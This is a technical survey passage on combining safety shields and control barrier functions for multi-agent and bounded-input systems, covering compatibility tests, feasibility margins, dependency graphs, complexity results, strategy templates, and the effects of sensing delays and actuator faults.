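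The only acceleration that avoids the first wall is (−1, −1), which means braking fully and swerving fully to one side. The only one that avoids the second wall is (−1, 1), with the swerve to the other side. Each barrier function therefore permits an input, but no input satisfies both. With unlimited acceleration, the vehicle could satisfy both by braking at (−2, 0). The conflict is real, because the vehicle needs half a unit of distance to stop at full braking and has only a quarter of a unit.

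Breeden and Panagou address this by designing each barrier function as if the inputs had tighter bounds. In the example, each function may assume only accelerations whose two components have absolute values that sum to at most 0.83. At the critical states, both functions then accept an acceleration of (−0.83, 0), which the vehicle can deliver. The tighter bounds also lower the speed limit, to about 0.64 when the vehicle is a quarter of a unit from the corner.

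Breeden and Panagou's theorem requires that no two control directions form an angle of more than 90 degrees. A corner sharper than a right angle violates this. In one example with such a corner, the two barrier functions together require braking of about 1.04, but only 1 is available. Breeden and Panagou then add a third barrier function that limits the speed towards the tip. Their general algorithm repeats this step. It finds states on the boundaries of several barrier functions where no input works, adds a function that excludes them, and checks again. This resembles trimming, but the algorithm may not terminate, and it can exclude more states than necessary.

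### Measuring how much room is left

The compatibility test extends easily to bounded inputs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds the actuator limits to the list of inequalities and applies Farkas' lemma to the longer list.

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, express the test as a margin that is negative exactly when the inequalities conflict. For each available input, they find the smallest slack among the inequalities, and the margin is the largest of these values. They prove that when the inequalities conflict, some weighted average of the requirements requires more than the actuators can deliver in that direction. At the right-angled corner, the two requirements average to braking at 2, but the vehicle can brake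 at only 1. With unbounded inputs, the actuators can deliver any amount in every direction, so a conflict is possible only if the directions cancel, as in the original test.

Yang and He use the margin to adjust a drone's commands before a conflict arises. At each step, their program predicts the margin half a second ahead for nine inputs between the ordinary filter's choice and the input with the largest margin. It selects the input closest to the ordinary choice that keeps the predicted margin above a threshold. If none does, it selects the one with the largest predicted margin.

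In simulation, four drones had to reach a vessel about 1,219 metres from the midpoint between two fixed radio stations while staying in communication range and avoiding each other. In all 20 runs, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted inputs after about 32 seconds. With the margin method, the drones changed course one or two seconds earlier and completed the task in all 20 runs. When the vessel was 10% closer, both versions succeeded in every run, and the margin method never intervened.

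A positive margin does not guarantee long-run safety. In a smaller test by Yang and He, one drone must stay within 500 metres of two stations. It starts 450 metres from each, flying away at 20.45 metres per second, and can accelerate or brake by at most 2 metres per second squared along each axis. The margin starts at 12.0. The ordinary filter lets the drone accelerate, and half a second later the margin is −0.19, although either range limit alone would still permit an input. The margin method keeps the next margin at 1.46. But the drone needs more than 100 metres to stop and has only about 50, so it will leave the permitted range whatever it does. The method checks only one step ahead, so, like the short lookahead for merged shields, it cannot guarantee permanent safety.

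A margin also covers only one state. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (2026) gives conditions under which barrier functions that are compatible at a region's corners are also compatible at every state between them.

### Gains that guarantee a permitted input

Some bounded systems do have permanent guarantees, provided the designer chooses suitable gains. A single tank shows how this can work. Its level x must stay between 0 and 4 and changes at the rate u + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. The filter has to allow for the worst disturbance in each direction, which gives

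u ≥ 1 − αx and u ≤ α(4 − x) − 1.

These are the inequalities of the two draining tanks, with x in place of x₁ and 4 − x in place of x₂. But these two quantities always sum to 4, so if α is at least 0.5, the inequalities are compatible at every level and remain so.

Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, prove a similar result for systems with one bounded input that controls acceleration. If the position must stay in a band of width D and the disturbance is at most w, a permitted input always exists if

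α ≥ 2w√(2/(D·a)).

Here a is the acceleration that remains available in either direction after the actuator has cancelled the worst disturbance and followed any acceleration of the limits. The theorem assumes that a is positive, that both barrier functions have the same gain, and that the two limits move together, so the width of the band stays constant. In the paper's example, an aircraft must stay in a band 20 metres wide that climbs at one metre per second. The disturbance can reach 5 metres per second squared, which leaves a at only 0.13 metres per second squared, so the gain must be at least about 8.7.

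For linear systems with linear limits, Mousavi and colleagues determine whether a suitable gain exists. They group the barrier functions that share a control direction. Each group requires the input in its direction to lie above certain bounds and below others, so the inequalities are compatible if the highest lower bound never exceeds the lowest upper bound. Actuator limits count as further bounds. This comparison assumes that the groups' directions are independent and that the actuators can supply any combination of values within each direction's limits.

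Raising the gain loosens an inequality in proportion to the system's distance from the corresponding limit, so it has no effect at the limit itself. For the draining tanks, the gain multiplies x₁ + x₂, which is zero when both tanks are empty, so no gain makes the inequalities compatible there. Mousavi and colleagues prove that such a conflict is the only obstacle to finding a gain that works if the admissible states form a bounded region with flat sides and all barrier functions share the same final gain. If there is no such conflict, their formula gives the smallest gain that works.

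One example is a vehicle on a line with five limits on its position and speed, whose acceleration must lie between −2 and 2. With the original gains, the filter's admissible set includes a state in which one limit requires an acceleration of at least 2.6. Halving the gain that determines how fast the vehicle may approach its position limits excludes that state, but it also reduces the set of allowed starting states. After this change, any common final gain of at least 7/19 guarantees that a vehicle starting from any admissible state will always have a permitted input.

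Their method can also handle more outputs than inputs, which the theorem on vector relative degree does not allow. In one example, an aircraft's aileron and rudder have to limit roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. Sideslip and load share one control direction, so the six limits form only two groups. In a nonlinear simulation, a filter for only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter for all three kept the load at or below 0.00771 g and the other two quantities within their limits. The proof covers only the linear model of the aircraft.

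### Staying in at least one safe set

All these filters require the system to satisfy every barrier function. Some tasks need only a minimum number of them to hold, such as keeping at least five of ten drones over an area. In that example, 638 different groups of drones would be acceptable, but *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses only ten inequalities, one per drone. The method sorts the barrier functions by value and relaxes the inequalities for those below the fifth largest. The designer still has to verify that the inequalities are compatible, but this is easier when each drone has its own dynamics and inputs, much as with independent tanks.

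A designer can also combine several small safe sets into a larger one. If each set has a controller that can keep the system inside it, the system can stay in their union by remaining in the set where it starts. A filter that lets the system move smoothly between sets needs a further condition. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single continuous filter keeps the system in the union if, wherever sets overlap, some available input strictly satisfies the inequalities of all the sets that contain the current state. An extra variable in the quadratic program relaxes the inequalities of the other sets. The theorem allows bounded inputs if the bounds are linear inequalities.

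One application is a satellite with weak actuators that must keep its heat shield within a safe angle. Each of five backup controllers can hold the satellite near a different orientation. A state counts as safe if at least one controller can bring the satellite safely into that controller's own small set of states within a fixed time. With all five, the satellite could follow a path up to the edge of the permitted angle, which it could not do with one. The program checks each predicted path only at regular intervals, and the proof assumes that the satellite also stays safe between checks.

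## How the conditions are checked, and what a check can miss

A designer can test whether component shields are compatible before the system runs, but some tests take far more computation than others. Suppose there are ten independent water tanks, each with its own pump and shield. The designer can rule out interference between the shields by checking in the model that no pump affects another tank. The designer could instead examine every step that the shields permit in the joint system, but each shield permits four combinations of level and pump setting, each with two possible next levels, which makes 8¹⁰ joint steps, or about 1.07 billion. It therefore makes sense to start with the check that takes the least computation and go further only if it is inconclusive.

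### The dependency graph

The check that takes the least work uses only the model's description. For each shield, the designer lists the variables it reads, the variables its actions can change, and the variables its requirement constrains. The designer then draws an arrow from shield A to shield B if B's actions can affect anything that A reads or constrains, directly or through other variables. Two shields also get arrows in both directions if they restrict the same action, if the system cannot execute every pair of their actions, or if one rule constrains the variables of both.

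If the graph splits into parts with no arrows between them, the product theorem applies to those parts, and only shields within the same part need further checking. The graph for the ten tanks has no arrows. With the spill, tank 2's shield has an arrow to tank 1's, because pump 1 also fills tank 2. No arrow runs the other way, so tank 1's shield works whatever pump 2 does, and the designer only has to repair tank 2's shield.

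An arrow does not prove a conflict. The small tank's shields against running dry and overflowing restrict the same pump, but both allow at least one common action at every level. A formula may also include a variable that doesn't affect its result. Reading the model can therefore produce unnecessary arrows, but it misses none if the description is complete.

Brorholt and colleagues use a dependency graph to decide the order in which to train agents. In their definition, agent i depends on agent j if changing j's policy alone can change the probability of something i observes. They say inspecting the model's formulas usually gives the same answer. The definition misses one kind of link that matters for safety. The two tanks on the platform do not affect each other's levels, so neither agent depends on the other, but the limit on the total weight still connects their shields.

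The dependency graph describes the system with its shields in place, and a shield can remove an arrow. For example, a car in the platoon would depend on the car behind it only because that car might crash into it. The shield of the car behind rules this out, so the graph has no arrow for that dependency.

### The overlap query

When n shields restrict the same action, the designer next searches for a state s that lies in every winning region W₁, …, Wₙ but has no action that all the shields permit, so P₁(s) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(s) is empty. The designer can write this as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver. For each of the m actions, the formula includes the condition that at least one shield forbids it.

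If the formula has no solution, the shields are compatible. Their intersection is then safe and never blocks, by the argument behind the one-step test. Otherwise, the solver returns a state where the shields conflict. The system may never reach that state, so the designer can next check whether it is reachable from the starting states. The shields' safety margins may also be the only cause of the conflict.

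Checking every state in turn takes at most n × N × m lookups, where N is the number of states. The coarsest robot model of Corsi and colleagues has 400 positions, about 21 headings and 85 inputs, or more than 700,000 combinations per shield. They store their shields as binary decision diagrams, which represent a logical function as a graph and merge its repeated parts. A single logical operation on two diagrams then intersects the shields. Another operation finds every state that has a shared action, and removing these states from the common winning region leaves all the conflicts at once. A diagram can be far smaller than the table it replaces, but in bad cases it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

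For barrier functions, the compatibility test with weighted control directions answers the same question over a continuous range of inputs.

### The rectangle test and full trimming

The overlap query cannot find failures when each shield restricts a different agent's actions, because these failures come from unsafe combinations of individually permitted actions. Let D be the set of safe joint states in which every shield is defined. The rectangle test searches for a state in D, one permitted action for each agent, and a possible next state outside D. If no such case exists, a system that starts in D stays there forever, and every shield always permits at least one action.

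In the z/p game with the ordinary projection, D contains the three safe states. The test shows that both agents may choose p in (0, 0), which leads to (1, 1). For two independent tanks, the test covers 9 states, 16 permitted pump settings and 64 transitions, none of which leaves D.

The rectangle test suits a SAT solver because the solver only has to find one bad combination. For the overlap query, the solver has to show that every action fails, and the formula becomes very long if there are many actions. Without a solver, the rectangle test can take as many steps as the joint system has transitions. With n agents that have m actions each, each state may have mⁿ joint actions.

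A failed rectangle test identifies a joint action that the designer can rule out by giving one agent right of way. The failure may also be harmless if the system can never reach the state where it occurs, in which case a smaller set D may pass.

If these checks do not settle the question, the designer can trim. Trimming takes time linear in the number of transitions, as computing a winning region does, provided the program revisits only the predecessors of deleted states. For agents with separate actions, trimming has to preserve a rectangle of permitted actions in each state, as in the certification of promises.

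| Check | What it needs | Highest cost | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency graph | the model's description | grows with the description, not the number of states | separate shields are enough | the shields may still be compatible |
| Overlap query | permissions for one shared action | n × N × m lookups | the intersection is safe and never blocks | some state has no shared action |
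| Rectangle test | permissions for separate actions and the joint transitions | one step per joint transition | the combination is safe and never blocks | some permitted joint action may leave D |
| Trimming | the combined permissions and the joint transitions | linear in the joint transitions | what remains is safe and never blocks | no restriction of these shields works from the starting state |

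### How the cost grows with the number of shields

A check that is linear in the number of joint transitions can still take a long time, because that number grows exponentially with the number of components. Researchers in supervisory control have studied how far this growth can be avoided. Their supervisors disable events in a machine, much as a masking shield forbids actions. They call a system nonblocking if every sequence of events can continue until the system completes its task. This differs from always having a permitted action, so the results below are only a guide for shields.

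Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, compares several cases in which each module is a deterministic automaton and is nonblocking on its own:

| Modules | Difficulty of checking the whole system |
|---|---|
| no events in common | none, because the whole is always nonblocking |
| a fixed number of modules | NL-complete, so solvable in polynomial time |
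| any number, with one event in common | NP-complete |
| any number, with any events in common | PSPACE-complete |

NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most experts believe none exists. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

Two machines that share only one event may still be unable to finish together. Suppose that event is the tick of a clock, and one machine can finish its task only at even ticks and the other only at odd ticks. Each can always finish eventually, but never at the same tick as the other. Masopust's proof for the case of one shared event uses modules that run in cycles whose lengths are primes or products of primes, so the first tick at which all of them can finish may be extremely late, if there is one at all.

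Rohloff and Lafortune show in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (2005) that many other questions about such systems are equally hard. They had already found this in *On the computational complexity of the verification of modular discrete-event systems* (2002), even for prefix-closed problems, which resemble pure safety because they have no task to complete. They conclude that splitting a system into modules can save a lot of space but not enough time.

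These are worst cases, and practical systems are often much easier. Masopust cites work by Malik in which a direct search handled several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. Simplifying each component before combining it with others can handle even larger systems. In *A Framework for Compositional Synthesis of Modular Nonblocking Supervisors*, Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian describe a program that did this and computed supervisors for systems with more than 10¹⁴ reachable states in less than 30 seconds.

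The requirements may not conflict. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues analysed several industrial-size models and found that the computed supervisors added no restrictions to those already in the requirements. If a system like that passes a check that takes little computation, there is no need to compute a supervisor.

*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) reports a case study in which computing four local supervisors took between 0.01 and 2.72 seconds each, while computing a single supervisor for the whole machine took about 4,006 seconds. Together, the local supervisors were exactly as permissive as the single one. However, confirming this by direct comparison requires computing the single supervisor that the local ones were supposed to replace.

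Even conditions on local views can be hard to check. According to *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), verifying the local conditions used in hierarchical and multi-agent supervisory control is PSPACE-complete when one event can lead to several states, and takes polynomial time otherwise. For the hard case, the paper suggests trying a fast sufficient condition before the exponential search.

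### Three shields that overlap only in pairs

Checking shields two at a time can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose a pump has speeds 1, 2 and 3, and in some state three shields permit {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Every pair shares a speed, so the pairwise checks pass, but the system blocks because no speed is in all three sets.

The number of actions determines how large the groups must be. If no action is allowed by all the shields, the designer can pick one shield that forbids each action. With m actions, these shields form a group of at most m that has no allowed action in common. Checking pairs is therefore enough for a pump that is only on or off, and checking groups of three is enough for a pump with three speeds.

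This rule doesn't help if the input can take any value in a continuous range. Helly's theorem gives a better one if the permitted sets are convex, which means that each set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. By this theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then all the sets do.

For a single input, convex sets are intervals, and checking pairs is enough. If every pair of intervals overlaps, the highest lower end is no higher than the lowest upper end, so every value between the two lies in all the intervals. This argument doesn't apply to the pump permissions above because {1, 3} has a gap at 2. For two inputs, such as acceleration and steering, the designer has to check triples, as in the example of the three barrier functions whose directions are 120 degrees apart.

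Helly's theorem helps when the search covers all states, because a query about three shields needs only the variables that those three read. In a single known state, the shields' known sets are easy to intersect without the theorem. With 20 shields and two inputs, there are 1,140 triples. If each shield reads two variables of its own, a triple involves 6 variables, while a single query about all the shields involves 40. If every triple passes, all 20 shields allow a common input in every state where they are all defined. A failed triple may be a false alarm, because the state where it fails may lie outside another shield's winning region.

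The actuator limits count as one more convex set. With two or more inputs, rounding them to a grid can also invalidate the conclusion, because the sets may overlap only between grid points.

### Templates for requirements with eventual goals

All these checks are less conclusive when a requirement includes an eventual goal, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. Such requirements generally have no most permissive shield, so the strategies the designer stores for one requirement may leave out the one that would have worked with another requirement.

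In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck store a large set of strategies in a form that is easy to combine. Their strategy template consists of three kinds of restriction on the system's moves:

- The system must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- A live group is a set of moves that lead towards a goal. If the system keeps returning to a state where one of these moves starts, it must keep making moves from the group.

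For a pure safety requirement, the template contains only unsafe moves and is the same as the most permissive shield. With live groups, a mask alone is not enough, because the controller must sometimes make the agent move towards the goal.

To combine two templates, the designer merges their lists of restrictions. The result is conflict-free if every state has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and if every state where a live group starts has such a move within that group. The check covers each state separately, like the overlap query. If it passes, a controller that deletes all unsafe and co-live moves and takes turns among the rest will meet both requirements. Building this controller takes time linear in the number of moves.

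If the check fails, the program requires the system to visit the conflicting states only finitely often, then computes new templates. For k requirements on n states, the total time is at most proportional to k·n^(2d+3), where d reflects the complexity of the most complex requirement. In the exact algorithm that Anand, Nayak and Schmuck use for comparison, the exponent is a sum over all the requirements.

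The method that makes the program this fast can also make it miss solutions. In one example, a requirement can be met either by visiting state b again and again or by staying in state a forever. Its template records only the first way, as a live group of moves towards b. A second requirement allows only finitely many visits to b, so its template marks the same moves as co-live. The merged template therefore has a conflict, and the program reports that no starting state works, but staying in a forever meets both requirements from every state.

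Such cases seem to be rare. The program found the full winning region in every one of more than 1,400 benchmark games. When requirements arrived one at a time, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for the exact solver. When all the requirements were available from the start, it averaged 60 milliseconds and the exact solver 47, although the program was faster in more than 90% of the games.

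*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to an agent and an opponent that move simultaneously. For safety requirements, the template is still the most permissive shield. For eventual goals, the agent may have to choose at random. In the paper's example, two robots move around a square of four cells, and one of them has to reach a green cell alone. The other robot can follow it forever if it always makes the same choice, but if it chooses randomly between clockwise and anticlockwise, it reaches a green cell alone with probability 1.

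For a live group, the template therefore requires the agent's probabilities of taking a useful action to add up to infinity over repeated visits. A positive probability at every visit is not enough, because if it is 1/2 at the first visit, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the agent has about a 29% chance of never taking the action. For co-live actions, the template requires the sum to be finite.

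The definition of conflict-free now requires that, for every action of the opponent, at least one live action that would make progress against it is neither unsafe nor co-live. Anand and colleagues prove that a conflict-free combination meets both requirements with probability 1 from every state that lies in both winning regions. Extracting a strategy takes time proportional to the product of the number of states and each side's number of actions.

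Conflicts were more frequent in this setting. In tests on four games, adding one more "again and again" goal caused a conflict in up to 36% of the random samples, depending on the size of the goal set. Adding further goals, or requirements to stay within a set from some point on, caused more conflicts. The opponent is an adversary without a shield, so the method combines several requirements for one agent rather than coordinating two shielded agents.

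### What every check takes for granted

A passed check applies to the model, and its guarantee carries over to the real system only if the model includes everything that can happen. For their grid, Corsi and colleagues require that, for every real position, input and disturbance, the real next position lies in a cell that the model lists as a possible successor. Their robot travels at most 0.04 units per step, and the model allows a disturbance of up to 0.01 units along each axis. If wheel slip exceeds that disturbance limit, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the shields passed the check. A model with discrete steps also covers only the end of each step, so the designer needs a separate margin for what happens in between.

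The checks also assume that all the shields act on the same current state. Suppose the small tank has to stay at level 2 or 3. The lower shield requires pumping at 2 and permits both actions at 3, while the upper shield forbids pumping at 3 and permits both actions at 2. They overlap at both levels, so the overlap query passes. Now suppose the lower shield receives each reading one step late:

| Previous level | Current level | Lower shield, late reading | Upper shield, current reading | Combined result |
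|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | pump | both | pump |
| 2 | 3 | pump | do not pump | no permitted action |
| 3 | 2 | both | both | both, but without pumping the level may fall to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | both | do not pump | do not pump |

The same delay causes blocking in one case and allows an unsafe action in another. The unsafe case triggers no warning because the sets overlap.

To detect the problem in advance, the designer has to include the delay in the model. The lower shield must then choose an action that is safe for every level the tank might have reached since the last reading. With the band from 2 to 3, it has to require pumping in every step, which conflicts with the upper shield at level 3, and trimming removes every state. The repair works for the original band from 1 to 3, because a lower shield that stores the last pump command requires pumping only when the level may have fallen to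 1. The level cannot be 3 in those cases, so this requirement never conflicts with the upper shield.

The shields must also finish deciding within the same step. If one shield checks a proposed action while another is still replacing it, the first may approve a combination that the system never executes, as happened to the robots at the border between two regions. Late decisions have the same effect as late readings, and late execution caused the drone crashes in the SOTER simulations.

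Finally, the actuators must carry out the chosen action. If an actuator may fail in a known way, the designer can remove its actions from the permission sets and repeat the overlap query. For the small tank, pumping is the only permitted action at level 1, so the repeated query shows that the system needs the pump.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck test their templates by marking the moves of a faulty actuator as unsafe. They ran the test on more than 200 games with randomly chosen faults. Even when 30% of the moves were unavailable, most games had no conflict, and the conflicts in the rest affected very few states. An engineer can use a list of these conflicts to decide which actuators need a backup. The test covers only actions that become unavailable. A valve that opens when told to close can lead to states missing from the model, so the designer has to add those outcomes and recompute the shields.
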